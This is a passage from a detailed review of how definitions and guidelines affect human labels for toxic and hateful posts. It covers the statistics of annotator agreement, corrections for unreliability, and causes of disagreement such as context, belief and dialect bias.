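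Hou then tested the detectors against the guided annotators' labels, using F1. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses toxic posts or flags harmless ones. The detectors trained on the original labels scored 0.73 and 0.74. Those trained on the GPT labels scored between 0.79 and 0.86, although they had fewer training examples.

The gain from guidelines is unclear, because a program that called every tweet toxic would also score 0.73 and 0.74, if the F1 for each label is weighted by how common the label is. Such a program would also match three of the four scores that the original-label detectors got against the unguided students' labels. These detectors had apparently learned to call almost every tweet toxic, as would be expected if about 94% of their training labels were "toxic". Hou's results therefore show that training on the GPT labels works better than calling every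 tweet toxic, but not how detectors trained on sound unguided labels would have done.

### Asking about features or asking about a rule

Balagopalan and colleagues used far more annotators, but they studied a different contrast. They invented rules for four settings: office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. The forum rule banned a comment if it did any of three things:

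1. made negative remarks about race, sexual orientation, gender, religion or another sensitive personal characteristic;
2. threatened a person, group or organisation;
3. used obscene language.

The researchers took 2,000 comments from Jigsaw's Civil Comments collection, choosing ones that might have at least one of these features. They recruited crowd workers in the United States and Canada and collected 20 answers per comment in each condition.

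In the feature condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule or knowing that anyone would use their answers to enforce it. If a worker said yes to any feature, the researchers counted the comment as a violation. In the rule condition, workers read the rule, said whether the comment broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. The comment task had 268 people in the feature condition and 258 in the rule condition.

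People were more likely to report features than to report a violation, though the two procedures should have been equivalent, since a comment breaks the rule exactly when it has at least one of the features. For comments, the average share of workers whose answers implied a violation was less than 8 percentage points higher in the feature condition. The absolute difference between the two shares for a comment averaged about 10 points. For meals and dogs, the feature condition produced 15 to 20 points more violations.

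Suppose Tom saw the refugee sentence in this experiment. He might say that it makes negative remarks about a sensitive characteristic, because it seems negative about refugees. But if he were asked whether the forum should reject it under the rule, he might decide, after some hesitation, that it isn't quite bad enough. The rule refers to the same feature, but his answer now has a consequence for the person who wrote the comment.

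Balagopalan and colleagues similarly suggest that people give borderline cases the benefit of the doubt when judging violations because a wrong answer could harm someone, whereas a wrong answer about a feature only misdescribes the comment. In *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, Balagopalan acknowledges that the team did not test why the difference arises. They did rule out some alternatives, since it made no significant difference whether workers judged the violation before or after the features, or whether the question asked about breaking the rule or complying with it.

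Some of the gap could also come from combining three answers. If a comment has none of the features but workers mistakenly say yes to each one 5% of the time, 14% of workers will say yes at least once (1 − 0.95³). Workers who answer a single question about a violation have only one chance to make this mistake. This can't fully explain the gap, because workers in the feature condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features across the four settings more often than workers in the rule condition did. But extra false positives are a risk for any project that splits a judgement into parts and counts a single yes as a positive label.

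The researchers also tested each comment separately and found a statistically significant difference for 3.5% of them. Chance alone could explain this result, because the test allows up to 5% of comments to appear different when there is no real difference. With only 20 answers on each side, a comment that divided workers fairly evenly also needed a gap of roughly 30 percentage points to count as significant. The average over all the comments provides the evidence that the question matters, but the data can't reliably identify which comments it affects.

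In most settings, the items people disagreed about were the most likely to differ between conditions, but comments were an exception. Among comments on which at least 80% of the feature workers' answers led to the same result, 4.9% differed significantly, so the figure for more disputed comments must have been below 3.5%. A post can therefore get nearly unanimous labels under one question and somewhat different labels under another, although chance could also account for these percentages.

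The gap might have arisen because workers who saw the rule knew more about the situation. The researchers tested this with a third condition, in which they asked about the same features but told workers the aim was to find out whether a comment was "respectful". If missing context had caused the gap, these answers should have been closer to those in the rule condition. Instead, the proportion of comments whose answers differed significantly from those in the rule condition rose to about 10%. This may be because "respectful" suggests a higher standard than the rule, since a comment can be disrespectful without being threatening or obscene. If so, telling workers this aim gave them a new standard as well as more context.

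All of these conditions gave workers some guidance. Even workers who didn't know the rule had three specific criteria to apply, such as whether a comment contained obscene language or a threat. An unguided worker would have to decide both what matters and how much of it makes a comment toxic. So the difference of less than 8 points measures the effect of asking about a violation instead of its parts, and doesn't show how far unguided labels would differ from either set of labels.

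Röttger and colleagues distinguish between prescriptive and descriptive annotation, but Balagopalan and colleagues class both as "descriptive", because an annotator who decides whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is still describing the post. Even a guided label may therefore differ from a decision to remove the post.

### Detectors trained on one kind of label and tested on the other

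The difference between labeling features and judging violations also affected automatic detectors. Balagopalan and colleagues trained some detectors on feature labels and others on rule labels, then tested both on new items with rule labels. In all four settings, the detectors trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often flagged items that people had not considered violations.

For comments, switching a small language model called ALBERT from feature labels to rule labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%. Keeping the feature labels but replacing ALBERT with BERT, a larger model, improved accuracy by only 2.1%. The results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and the gap in accuracy was not significant in some of the researchers' tests. Still, the right labels could plausibly help more than a somewhat larger model, since even a model that predicted the feature labels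 perfectly would reproduce their higher rate of violations.

The detectors may have exaggerated the difference between the labels. In a preliminary analysis of comments that mention men or women, the two kinds of detector differed by 13 to 15 percentage points in how often they predicted a violation, although the underlying labels differed by less than 8 points on average. A yes-or-no detector can turn a small difference in label share, such as 48% against 54%, into opposite predictions.

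This test uses the rule labels as the correct answers, so it favours detectors trained on them. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the decisions people would make when enforcing a rule. The feature labels would be better for measuring how much obscene language appears in a forum.

### Using unguided labels to enforce a policy

A company that wants to enforce its own policy may be tempted to train a detector on an existing toxicity dataset instead of paying for new labels. According to MIT News, developers often reuse data this way, and details of how the labels were gathered may appear only in an appendix or never be published. Balagopalan and colleagues give Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scoring service, as an example of a system that uses descriptions of content to judge whether it breaks rules.

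The resulting errors can go in either direction. Feature labels made detectors too harsh for the forum rule. If a company adopted Hou's rule as its policy, the marketing student's unguided labels would be too lenient, missing 121 of the 325 tweets (37%) that one trained annotator called toxic. Unguided labels can also be too strict. In the refugee experiment, unguided participants called more than twice as many tweets hate speech as they wanted Twitter to ban.

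If the only problem is that the old labels are too strict or too lenient, a company can change the cut-off. For example, it could act on a post only if 80% of annotators, rather than half, called it toxic. This requires the individual answers or the share of annotators who chose each label, which many datasets don't keep. *Web(er) of Hate* reports that most hate speech datasets combine the answers into a single label, and that 48 of them use a simple majority. According to the survey, this is appropriate for prescriptive labels but counterproductive for descriptive ones, which are meant to record a range of opinion.

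No cut-off helps when unguided annotators judge posts by different criteria from those in the policy. If a policy bans claims that a minority is a burden on public funds, but most unguided annotators see the refugee sentence as ordinary political complaint, the sentence will have a low label share. A cut-off low enough to catch it would also catch many posts that the policy allows. Arhin and colleagues found this kind of mismatch when they relabelled posts according to whether the posts contained offensive words.

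Korre and colleagues gave new annotators an old dataset's definition of hate speech and found that sharing a written definition doesn't guarantee matching labels. Labels also depend on who the annotators were, especially if they were unguided and applied their own standards. *Web(er) of Hate* found that 78 datasets, more than half of those it surveyed, report nothing about annotators' demographics.

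The safest remedy is to label posts under the policy itself, as *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* did for its audit of Twitter. The match is still imperfect, because annotators saw only the text and could not recognise a violation that depended on a picture that a Twitter moderator might have seen.

A company that can't afford to relabel a whole training set can still label a smaller test set under its policy and see how often a detector trained on older data mislabels those posts. A few hundred posts would be enough to show a gap as large as the one between Hou's guided and unguided annotators. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend such a test set and suggest further training on labels collected under the policy. According to MIT News, they had not yet tested how well a small amount of this training would work.

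*RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (2021) shows another way to check for a mismatch. The researchers worked with a major German newspaper and had crowd workers label comments that the newspaper's moderators had already handled. A newspaper can compare the two sets of judgements to see where crowd labels differ from its own decisions before it trains a detector on the crowd labels.

The table lists the main comparisons. Only the first two compare guided with unguided labels.

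| Comparison | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues: short definition or none | Correlation between the groups' label shares | 0.895 | Only 20 tweets, all from hostile hashtags |
| Hou: detailed rule or none | Kappa between individual annotators | 0.29 to 0.40 | Two annotators per condition, with different backgrounds |
| Hou: new labels or original labels | Kappa between each annotator and the original label | −0.09 to −0.04 | Probable mix-up of label codes |
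| Balagopalan and colleagues: features or rule, for comments | Average difference in the share of violations | Under 8 points, higher for features | No unguided group |

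## Does a high correlation show that both kinds of label measure the same thing?

A high correlation alone does not show that guided and unguided labels measure the same thing. In the refugee-tweet experiment, the guided and unguided label shares had a correlation of 0.895, and Ross and colleagues concluded that both "measure the same underlying construct". They have a good case, because individuals disagreed so much that the correlation could hardly have been higher. But the experiment used only 20 tweets, a correlation is unaffected by a general rise or fall in the labels, and people would probably judge tweets of this kind the same way whether they applied Twitter's rule or their own judgement.

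Garg and colleagues repeat the conclusion in their survey without these qualifications. They also wrongly describe the labels as coming from before and after annotators received guidelines. Two separate groups did the labelling, so the experiment can't show whether anyone changed their answers.

### Why the correlation could hardly have been higher

Even two groups with identical instructions would not produce a correlation of 1, because their members differ. If 60% of all potential annotators would call "the refugees will live off our money" hate speech, two people chosen at random would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). In groups of 25 and 31 people, the shares calling it hate speech would each be near 60%, but they would differ by ten percentage points or more nearly half the time.

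Chance errors like these lower the correlation between two sets of labels, an effect known as attenuation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for it in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first set × reliability of the second set)

The true correlation is the one researchers would find if they could ask an unlimited number of people. They can estimate it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Each reliability is the correlation to expect between the shares of toxic labels from two groups of the same size with the same instructions.

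The reliability of a group's shares depends on how many people are in the group. If rho is the reliability of one person's labels and k is the number of people, the Spearman-Brown formula gives:

reliability of a label share = k·rho / (1 + (k − 1)·rho)

As k grows, individual errors cancel out more, while the real differences between posts remain. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a dataset in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95, as the formula predicts. Wong and Paritosh also had crowd workers repeat the whole task twice. A prediction based on only two ratings per pair closely matched the agreement between the two repeats' averages.

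The formula requires the intraclass correlation, rho, but the alphas in the refugee experiment, 0.18 to 0.29, can replace it because the two measures are almost the same for yes-or-no labels. With an alpha of 0.18, for example, the guided group's shares have a reliability of 25 × 0.18 / (1 + 24 × 0.18), or 0.85.

| | If alpha is 0.18 | If alpha is 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of guided shares (25 people) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
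| Reliability of unguided shares (31 people) | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Highest correlation to expect | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Estimated true correlation (0.895 divided by the row above) | 1.04 | 0.97 |

The observed 0.895 is in the middle of the range from 0.86 to 0.92, as expected if the definition had no effect on how people ranked the tweets. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but Wong and colleagues note that the correction sometimes produces estimates above 1. Here, an observed correlation that was slightly high by chance, or an alpha that was slightly low, would be enough to produce one.

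Alpha probably makes the highest expected correlation look slightly too low, because it counts consistent differences in strictness as disagreement. Everyone in a group labelled all 20 tweets, so a strict person raised most of the shares and had little effect on the correlation. If strictness accounted for a tenth of the variation in labels, the highest expected correlation at an alpha of 0.25 would be 0.91 instead of 0.90.

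The correction also assumes that the chance errors in one set of labels are unrelated to those in the other. This is reasonable for the refugee tweets, since no one was in both groups.

The same arithmetic explains how a correlation near 0.9 can come from people who agree so little. If one guided person and one unguided person labelled the tweets, the expected correlation between their answers would be only 0.18 to 0.29, even if the true correlation were 1. Ross and colleagues suggest averaging several people's labels but warn that this doesn't make the original data more reliable. Wong and Paritosh agree that the reliability of single labels, which describes the labelling process, is different from the reliability of the average, which describes the data people go on to use. They recommend reporting both. They knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes, which many projects use as their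 final labels.

### What 20 tweets leave uncertain

If we treat the 20 tweets as a random sample from a larger collection, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.96. A correlation of 0.96 is compatible with perfect correspondence. But dividing 0.75 by the higher of the two maximums, 0.92, gives a true correlation of about 0.81, so about a third of the variation in guided shares (1 − 0.81²) would be unrelated to the unguided shares.

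That would be a substantial difference, and the experiment could easily have missed it. The result therefore rules out a weak relationship between the two kinds of label, but it doesn't show that they measure the same thing.

### The same ranking with different labels

Labels can differ even when their correlation is perfect, because a perfect correlation means only that a straight-line formula, such as subtracting 0.2, converts one set of shares into the other. In this invented example, a definition lowers the share for each of five posts by exactly 0.2.

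| Post | Unguided share | Guided share | Unguided majority | Guided majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | Hateful | Hateful |
| B | 0.65 | 0.45 | Hateful | Not hateful |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | Hateful | Not hateful |
| D | 0.55 | 0.35 | Hateful | Not hateful |
| E | 0.20 | 0.00 | Not hateful | Not hateful |

The correlation is exactly 1, yet the majority of annotators call four posts hateful without the definition and one with it. Either set of shares could be used to find the most hateful posts, but a detector trained on the guided majority labels would flag far fewer posts than one trained on the unguided majority labels.

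Shifts of this size do occur: Hou's guided and unguided annotators differed by 21.5 percentage points. The smaller drop in hate speech labels in the refugee experiment may have been due to chance. We can't tell from the correlation, because it would be 0.895 either way.

The choice of posts is a harder problem, because a statistic can't measure a difference on posts that nobody labelled. For example, a sixth post in the table might be a vicious insult aimed at bankers. Many people would call it hateful by their own judgement, but Twitter's rule did not cover occupation. If the unguided share were 0.8 and the guided share 0.1, adding this one post would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.66.

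The refugee tweets were unlikely to include such a post. They came from hashtags hostile to refugees and Islam, so most of their targets belonged to groups that the rule at least arguably protected. An annotator who checked whether the target was protected would usually have given the same label as one who never considered it, even if the two had different ideas of hate speech.

### Correcting the kappas in Hou's experiment

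In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, the kappas between guided and unguided annotators were only 0.29 to 0.40. Each kappa compares the labels of two individuals, so unreliability lowers it much more than it lowers a correlation between group averages.

Wong and colleagues adapted Spearman's correction to this situation by dividing the kappa between two groups by the square root of the product of the kappas within each group. They tested it on labels for facial expressions in videos, produced separately by annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For awe, kappa was 0.08 between Mexico City and Budapest and about 0.12 within each city. The corrected value was 0.69, so a large part of the apparent disagreement between the two cities was disagreement that also existed within each of them.

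For contentment, the correction barely changed kappa between Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, which went from −0.03 to −0.06. Kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, so people in each city agreed among themselves about which faces showed contentment, but not with people in the other city. Low agreement between groups can come from noise or from a real difference, and the correction helps to tell which.

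In Hou's experiment, kappa was 0.52 for the unguided pair and 0.75 for the guided pair. The square root of their product, 0.62, gives corrected values from 0.46 to 0.64. On these figures, noise explains part of the gap between guided and unguided annotators, but much of the gap remains unexplained.

These kappa values are not directly comparable with the corrected correlation for the refugee tweets. For yes-or-no labels, kappa equals the correlation only if both annotators say yes equally often, and the guided annotators said yes far more often.

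Ordinary correlations between guided and unguided annotators, calculated from the same published figures, range from 0.36 to 0.43. The same correction raises them to between 0.57 and 0.68. The corrected values are probably still too low, because when one person calls 54% of tweets toxic and another calls 81% toxic, the correlation between their yes-or-no answers can't exceed 0.52, however similarly they rank the tweets.

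Statisticians use the tetrachoric correlation for this case. It assumes that annotators place posts along a continuous scale and then apply their own cut-offs. A rough calculation for Hou's annotators, corrected in the same way, gives about 0.75 to 0.8.

| Measure of the match between guided and unguided labels | Observed | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee tweets, correlation between label shares | 0.895 | 0.97 to 1.04 |
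| Hou's tweets, kappa | 0.29 to 0.40 | 0.46 to 0.64 |
| Hou's tweets, correlation between yes-or-no answers | 0.36 to 0.43 | 0.57 to 0.68 |

The two studies contradict each other less than 0.895 and 0.29 make it seem. A true correlation of 0.8 would be near the bottom of the plausible range for the refugee tweets. Hou's figures are also very uncertain, because the reliability of each kind of label comes from a single pair of people. The guided pair's group discussion may have raised their agreement, which would make the corrected values too low.

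Still, the looser match in Hou's experiment is unsurprising given the guidelines. Twitter's rule is close to what many people already understand by hate speech. Hou's scoring system is designed to differ from everyday judgement, and the tweets contained a lot of casual swearing and African American English, on which the two are likely to differ.

How well guided labels match unguided ones therefore probably depends on the guidelines and the posts. If so, no single correlation can show whether the two kinds of toxicity label measure the same thing in general, and the survey's summary is too broad. The refugee experiment supports at most a claim about one short definition and one kind of tweet.

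### Correlations with labels for something else

Researchers who design psychological tests look for two kinds of evidence that a test measures what they intend. A test has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it correlates less strongly with measures of different things. For example, a new anxiety test should correlate strongly with existing anxiety tests, but if it correlates just as strongly with depression tests, it may be measuring general unhappiness.

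The correlation of 0.895 is convergent evidence, but it would be easier to interpret if we also knew how strongly the guided hate speech labels correlate with something related but different, such as the unguided group's ratings of offensiveness. If that correlation were also about 0.9, both groups might just have been responding to how harsh the tweets sounded. Ross and colleagues collected the ratings needed to calculate this second correlation but did not report it.

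Labels for different qualities can correlate this strongly. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people rated how offensive posts were, both to themselves and to anyone, and how racist they were. The correlation between offensiveness and racism was 0.84 over all posts, although a post can be offensive without being racist. It was 0.80 for posts in the study's anti-Black category but only 0.41 for posts in African American English and 0.31 for vulgar posts.

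The same people gave both ratings, which may have raised these correlations, so the 0.84 is not strictly comparable with the 0.895. Part of the drop for vulgar posts may also have occurred because their racism ratings varied little, if few of the posts seemed racist to anyone. But someone who had seen only the anti-Black posts might well have concluded that ratings of offensiveness and racism measured the same thing. The refugee tweets were similar, since the researchers had also collected them for their hostility towards particular groups.

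The question about banning tweets provides one piece of discriminant evidence against the idea that guided and unguided labels measure the same thing. The guided group's hate speech and ban answers were so similar that their correlation must have been about 0.92. In the unguided group, people answered yes so much less often about bans than about hate speech that the correlation can't have been higher than 0.56, even if they wanted to ban only tweets they considered hate speech.

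If the guided and unguided hate speech labels measured the same thing, they should relate similarly to other judgements. A difference in these relationships is weak evidence that the labels measure different things, though, because Twitter's rule may have changed only how people understood the ban question.

### Do annotators distinguish hateful, offensive and toxic?

A discriminant test makes sense only if annotators see a difference between the qualities being compared. In *How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations*, Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared how the labels "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" overlapped and how much information each one carried, and they also analysed the content. They found that annotators did not use the three terms interchangeably, although researchers often treat them as interchangeable when writing instructions.

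*"HOT" ChatGPT* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports human labels for 3,481 comments about political news from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five crowd workers judged each comment as hateful or not, offensive or not, and toxic or not, using a short definition of each term. A majority applied at least one of the labels to 1,100 comments, but only 263 of these received all three. Of the 803 toxic comments, 622 were also offensive and 181 were not.

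Ordinary disagreement between people can't easily explain these mismatches, because the same five workers answered for all three terms. If each worker had treated the terms as synonyms, the three majority labels would have been identical apart from occasional mistakes. Still, 77% of the comments labeled toxic were also labeled offensive, so two labels can overlap heavily and still have different boundaries. A correlation calculated over all 3,481 comments would mainly reflect where the labels agree, including on the 2,381 comments that received none of them.

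According to Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues, features of the definitions and characteristics of the annotators explain much of the difference in how people used the terms. This complicates the comparison with unguided labels, because unguided annotators have no definition to separate "hateful" from "offensive", and some may use "hate speech" for anything that offends them. If so, a definition could make the hate speech label more distinct from similar labels even if it hardly changed the ranking of the most hateful posts. The workers in Li and colleagues' data all had definitions, so their labels can't show whether this happens.

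In the relabelling study by Korre and colleagues, a detector's accuracy depended on the definition behind the test labels. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that annotators always label the same property regardless of their instructions.

### What a claim of sameness would need

The most useful addition to the refugee experiment would be a third group that labelled the tweets without a definition. The correlation between the two unguided groups would show how high a correlation can get when the instructions are identical, without formulas or alpha as a stand-in. Guided and unguided labels could then be considered equivalent only if they correlated about as strongly as the two unguided sets. A similar comparison that needs no new labels would split the existing unguided group in half at random. With an alpha of 0.25, the halves should have a correlation of about 0.84.

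With 200 tweets instead of 20, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.895 would narrow to about 0.86 to 0.92. The sample should also include posts on which the researchers expect the definition and intuition to disagree, such as insults to groups that the rule does not protect, or polite arguments for driving out a group that it protects. A random sample might contain too few of these posts to affect the correlation, so researchers should report the results for them separately.

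Researchers would also need to compare the levels of the labels, most simply by counting how many majority labels change when annotators see the definition. Some would change by chance even with identical instructions, especially for posts that about half the annotators call toxic, and the third group would show how many.

Asking every group to rate offensiveness too would provide the missing discriminant evidence. If guided and unguided hate speech labels measure the same thing, guided hate speech shares should match unguided hate speech shares more closely than they match unguided offensiveness ratings, and both kinds of label should have a similar relationship to offensiveness.

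Finally, the result should hold for other annotators, because agreement in one place may not extend to another, as with the labels for contentment. Guided and unguided annotators recruited from the same place may give similar labels partly because they share a background. A definition written in California might change the labels much more in a country where people have different views of what counts as toxic.

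## What disagreement remains, and should guidelines try to remove it?

Annotators who share a definition still disagree about many posts. Some make mistakes, lack context or answer differently on different days, and some hold different beliefs about what is hateful. Whether guidelines should try to remove this disagreement depends on whether the labels will be used to enforce a policy or to study people's opinions.

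Experience does not give annotators a shared standard of toxicity. In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) gave 50 online comments and the same definition of toxicity to two pools of experienced annotators. Agreement (alpha) was 0.40 among four people with a year of experience in subjective labelling and 0.27 among six people with at least five years. Both pools agreed much more about profanity (0.81 and 0.59). The samples are too small to show that experience reduces agreement.

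*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traces such disagreement to the annotators, the comments, the instructions or chance. It separates reducible disagreement, which shrinks as annotators get more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which remains because people have different opinions. But a rule can make people give the same answer without changing their opinions, as detailed guidelines probably did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Guidelines can therefore remove even "irreducible" disagreement from the labels, so researchers argue about whether they should.

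### Mistakes and gaps in the guidelines

Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, tried to separate mistakes from genuine disagreement by rereading comments that had divided their annotators. They had master's students in data science relabel 1,983 Wikipedia comments from an earlier Jigsaw dataset, with most comments labelled by five students. A comment counted as toxic if it was an insult or incited hatred or violence. Alpha was 0.57.

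The researchers then examined 60 comments that three students had called toxic and two had not. They judged 46 open to interpretation, seven clearly toxic, and four clearly non-toxic, so mistakes explain the split on about 11 of the 60 (18%). On the four non-toxic comments, the mistaken students were in the majority, so a majority vote would have produced the wrong label.

These proportions apply only to close votes. When one student disagrees with four others, a mistake may be a more likely explanation. The sorting also depends on the researchers' own reading of each comment, which other people might dispute.

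Some of the 46 open cases may come from gaps in the guidelines. Twelve of the 60 comments attacked something other than a person, such as another editor's changes to an article. The definition of an insult allowed for such attacks but left students to decide how harsh the criticism had to be. Five comments contained toxic language in a quotation. Zhang and colleagues call quotations a grey area, because some annotators judge the quoted words and others judge the reason for quoting them. A written rule could settle many of these cases.

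The clearest gap was in marking the words that named the target of each toxic comment. Pachinger and colleagues considered this the most objective part of the students' task, but alpha was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. When the researchers checked 30 passages that three students had marked and two had not, they found that 29 did name a target. Many comments mentioned the target several times, and some students marked the first mention while others marked the one closest to the insult. One more sentence in the guidelines, saying which mentions to mark, could have prevented much of this disagreement.

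The researchers also reviewed 50 of the 155 comments that Jigsaw's annotators had called toxic but that were neither toxic nor vulgar under the new labels. Eight were toxic only under a broader definition, for example because they accused someone of lying. The researchers saw nothing toxic in 14, and found that their own annotators had missed vulgar language in eight. They attributed the disagreement on 26 to subjective interpretation, but five of these contained slang or abbreviations and four had too little context, so more information might have resolved those nine.

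### Annotators who change their own answers

Two people who disagree about a label might not each give the same answer a second time. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested this with German speakers fluent in English. The participants labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, using a short definition and two examples. Two to eight weeks later, they labelled the same texts again, with half of the texts in the other language. The results cover 22 people who finished both rounds and passed every attention check.

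| | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One person, two rounds | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Two different people | 64.2% | 0.28 |

Individual consistency ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest figure is strange, because someone answering at random would repeat about half their answers. Switching languages did not make people less consistent.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from inconsistency. Suppose each person has a fixed probability of calling a given text hateful, and each answer is independent. In this study, a person's two answers differed 25.5% of the time. Two people with identical probabilities would differ equally often. The actual rate of disagreement between people was 35.8%, so about 70% of it (25.5 / 35.8) would exist even if everyone had the same standard. The rest would come from lasting differences between people.

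The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some participants may have remembered their first answers, which would hide inconsistency, while others may have changed their minds for good reasons.

People also tended to contradict themselves on the same texts that divided the group, with a correlation of 0.62 between agreement with themselves and agreement with each other. This suggests another interpretation of the 46 open cases among the Wikipedia comments, which is that borderline comments may divide annotators because few of them have a firm view.

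Asking several people reduces this problem, even without better guidelines. The majority's answer was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of texts. Closer supervision may help too. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.89 for experts who repeated a similar task under stricter conditions, but those experts labelled different material, so it is unclear how much supervision contributed.

### Missing context

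Someone who sees only the sentence "the refugees will live off our money" can't tell whether the writer believes it or is mocking people who do. Zhang and colleagues list missing context among the causes of disagreement that more information can reduce. However, *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) found that people agreed less when they saw more of the context.

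The researchers collected 1,500 comments that moderators had removed from Reddit. Some annotators saw only the comment, while others also saw the title and image of the post it replied to. All of them used a broad definition of toxicity as hurtful, derogatory or obscene content. The researchers divided the comments into three batches of 500 to compare annotators by gender, political orientation and age. Three people from each demographic group labelled each comment in each condition.

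The table shows the share of comments that a majority of each group called toxic. The political groups labelled a different set of comments than the men and women did.

| Annotators | Comment only | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Men | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Left-leaning | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Centre | 23.4% | 31.0% |
| Right-leaning | 10.2% | 4.8% |

Context raised the share of toxic labels in four of these groups and roughly halved it among right-leaning annotators. With context, kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.20 in the gender batch and from 0.22 to 0.10 in the age batch. In the politics batch, kappa was low both without context (0.11) and with it (0.09).

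The question annotators were asked may explain part of the change. Those with context judged whether the whole sample was toxic, including the title and image, so a harmless reply to an offensive picture could count as toxic. Each condition also had different annotators. A better test of context would show everyone the whole exchange but ask only about the comment.

Still, the results give reason not to treat agreement among annotators who lack context as a sign of good labels. Annotators may agree about a comment because none of them knows what it refers to. Pachinger and colleagues attributed only four of their 60 disputed comments to missing context, but a review of disputed comments can't find those that everyone agreed on because they lacked context. Guidelines that tell annotators to judge the words alone might raise agreement, but annotators would then miss abuse that depends on the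 conversation.

### Differences of belief and identity

Beliefs can strongly affect labels when annotators have no definition to apply. In one of the two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts, five of which were anti-Black, and answered questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Those who thought hate speech does more harm found the posts more offensive (0.45).

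Race made a smaller difference. On average, Black participants rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts at 3.85 out of 5, and white participants rated it at 3.59. Recruiting a racially mixed group therefore doesn't guarantee a full range of beliefs.

Group identity also explains little of the overall disagreement in data that Dutta and colleagues analysed. LGBTQ people, African Americans and a control pool from neither group rated comments for toxicity. Alpha within each pool was between 0.20 and 0.27, and a comparable score between pools was only slightly lower, at 0.18 to 0.21. After Wong and colleagues' correction for disagreement within groups, agreement between pools was 0.80 to 0.84, where 1 would mean that people from different pools agreed as well as people from the same pool.

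Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals in the same pool. But an average over many comments can hide large differences on the few that concern a particular group. The gaps may also have been narrower because these annotators all had a definition, while the people in *Annotators with Attitudes* did not.

### A bias that annotators share

Annotators who agree with one another can all share the same bias. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found signs of this in labels for tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In the collection by Davidson and colleagues, the estimated probability that a tweet was in this dialect had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on the collection flagged 46% of the dialect's inoffensive tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of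 inoffensive tweets in English associated with white Americans.

A correlation like this could arise if the collection simply contained more offensive tweets in one dialect. The researchers therefore ran an experiment to see whether information about the author would change the labels. They took 1,351 tweets from two datasets and assigned a separate group of crowd workers to each of three conditions:

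- **Control:** 110 workers saw only the tweet.
- **Dialect:** 143 workers also saw which dialect a program thought the tweet was in.
- **Race:** 81 workers also saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect.

Five workers in each condition judged every tweet. They answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

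| Question | Control | Dialect | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings on the first question. On the second, only the information about race had a significant effect.

Workers in these two conditions received advice as well as information. Their instructions said that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples that African American English speakers consider harmless. Some workers may have followed this advice without changing their own reaction. Sap and colleagues add that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about 75% of them were white.

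The guidance reduced the bias without removing it, and Röttger and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that prompts alone can't eliminate implicit bias. It is hard to say how much bias remained without labels from speakers of the dialect, who might also have found some of the tweets offensive. The experiment does show that some offensiveness ratings depended on what workers knew about the author. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) accordingly attributes part of the problem to the annotation rather than the tweets.

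### One standard or many views?

The argument for removing disagreement is strongest when labels have consequences. If a platform removes one post and leaves up another that says the same thing, its users can't tell what the policy is. Röttger and colleagues, who consider prescriptive and descriptive annotation equally legitimate, add that written guidelines show which belief the project wants its labels to reflect. People can read the rule, object to it and ask for a change, which they can't do with the unwritten standards that unguided annotators apply.

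Supporters of descriptive annotation worry that a single standard leaves out some views. Suppose guidelines state that calling refugees a financial burden is not hate speech. Tom, the imagined reader who takes the refugee sentence to describe refugees as parasites, now has to label it "not hateful", and agreement rises. Anyone who later downloads the dataset sees a unanimous label and may mistake a decision by whoever wrote the guidelines for a fact about the sentence.

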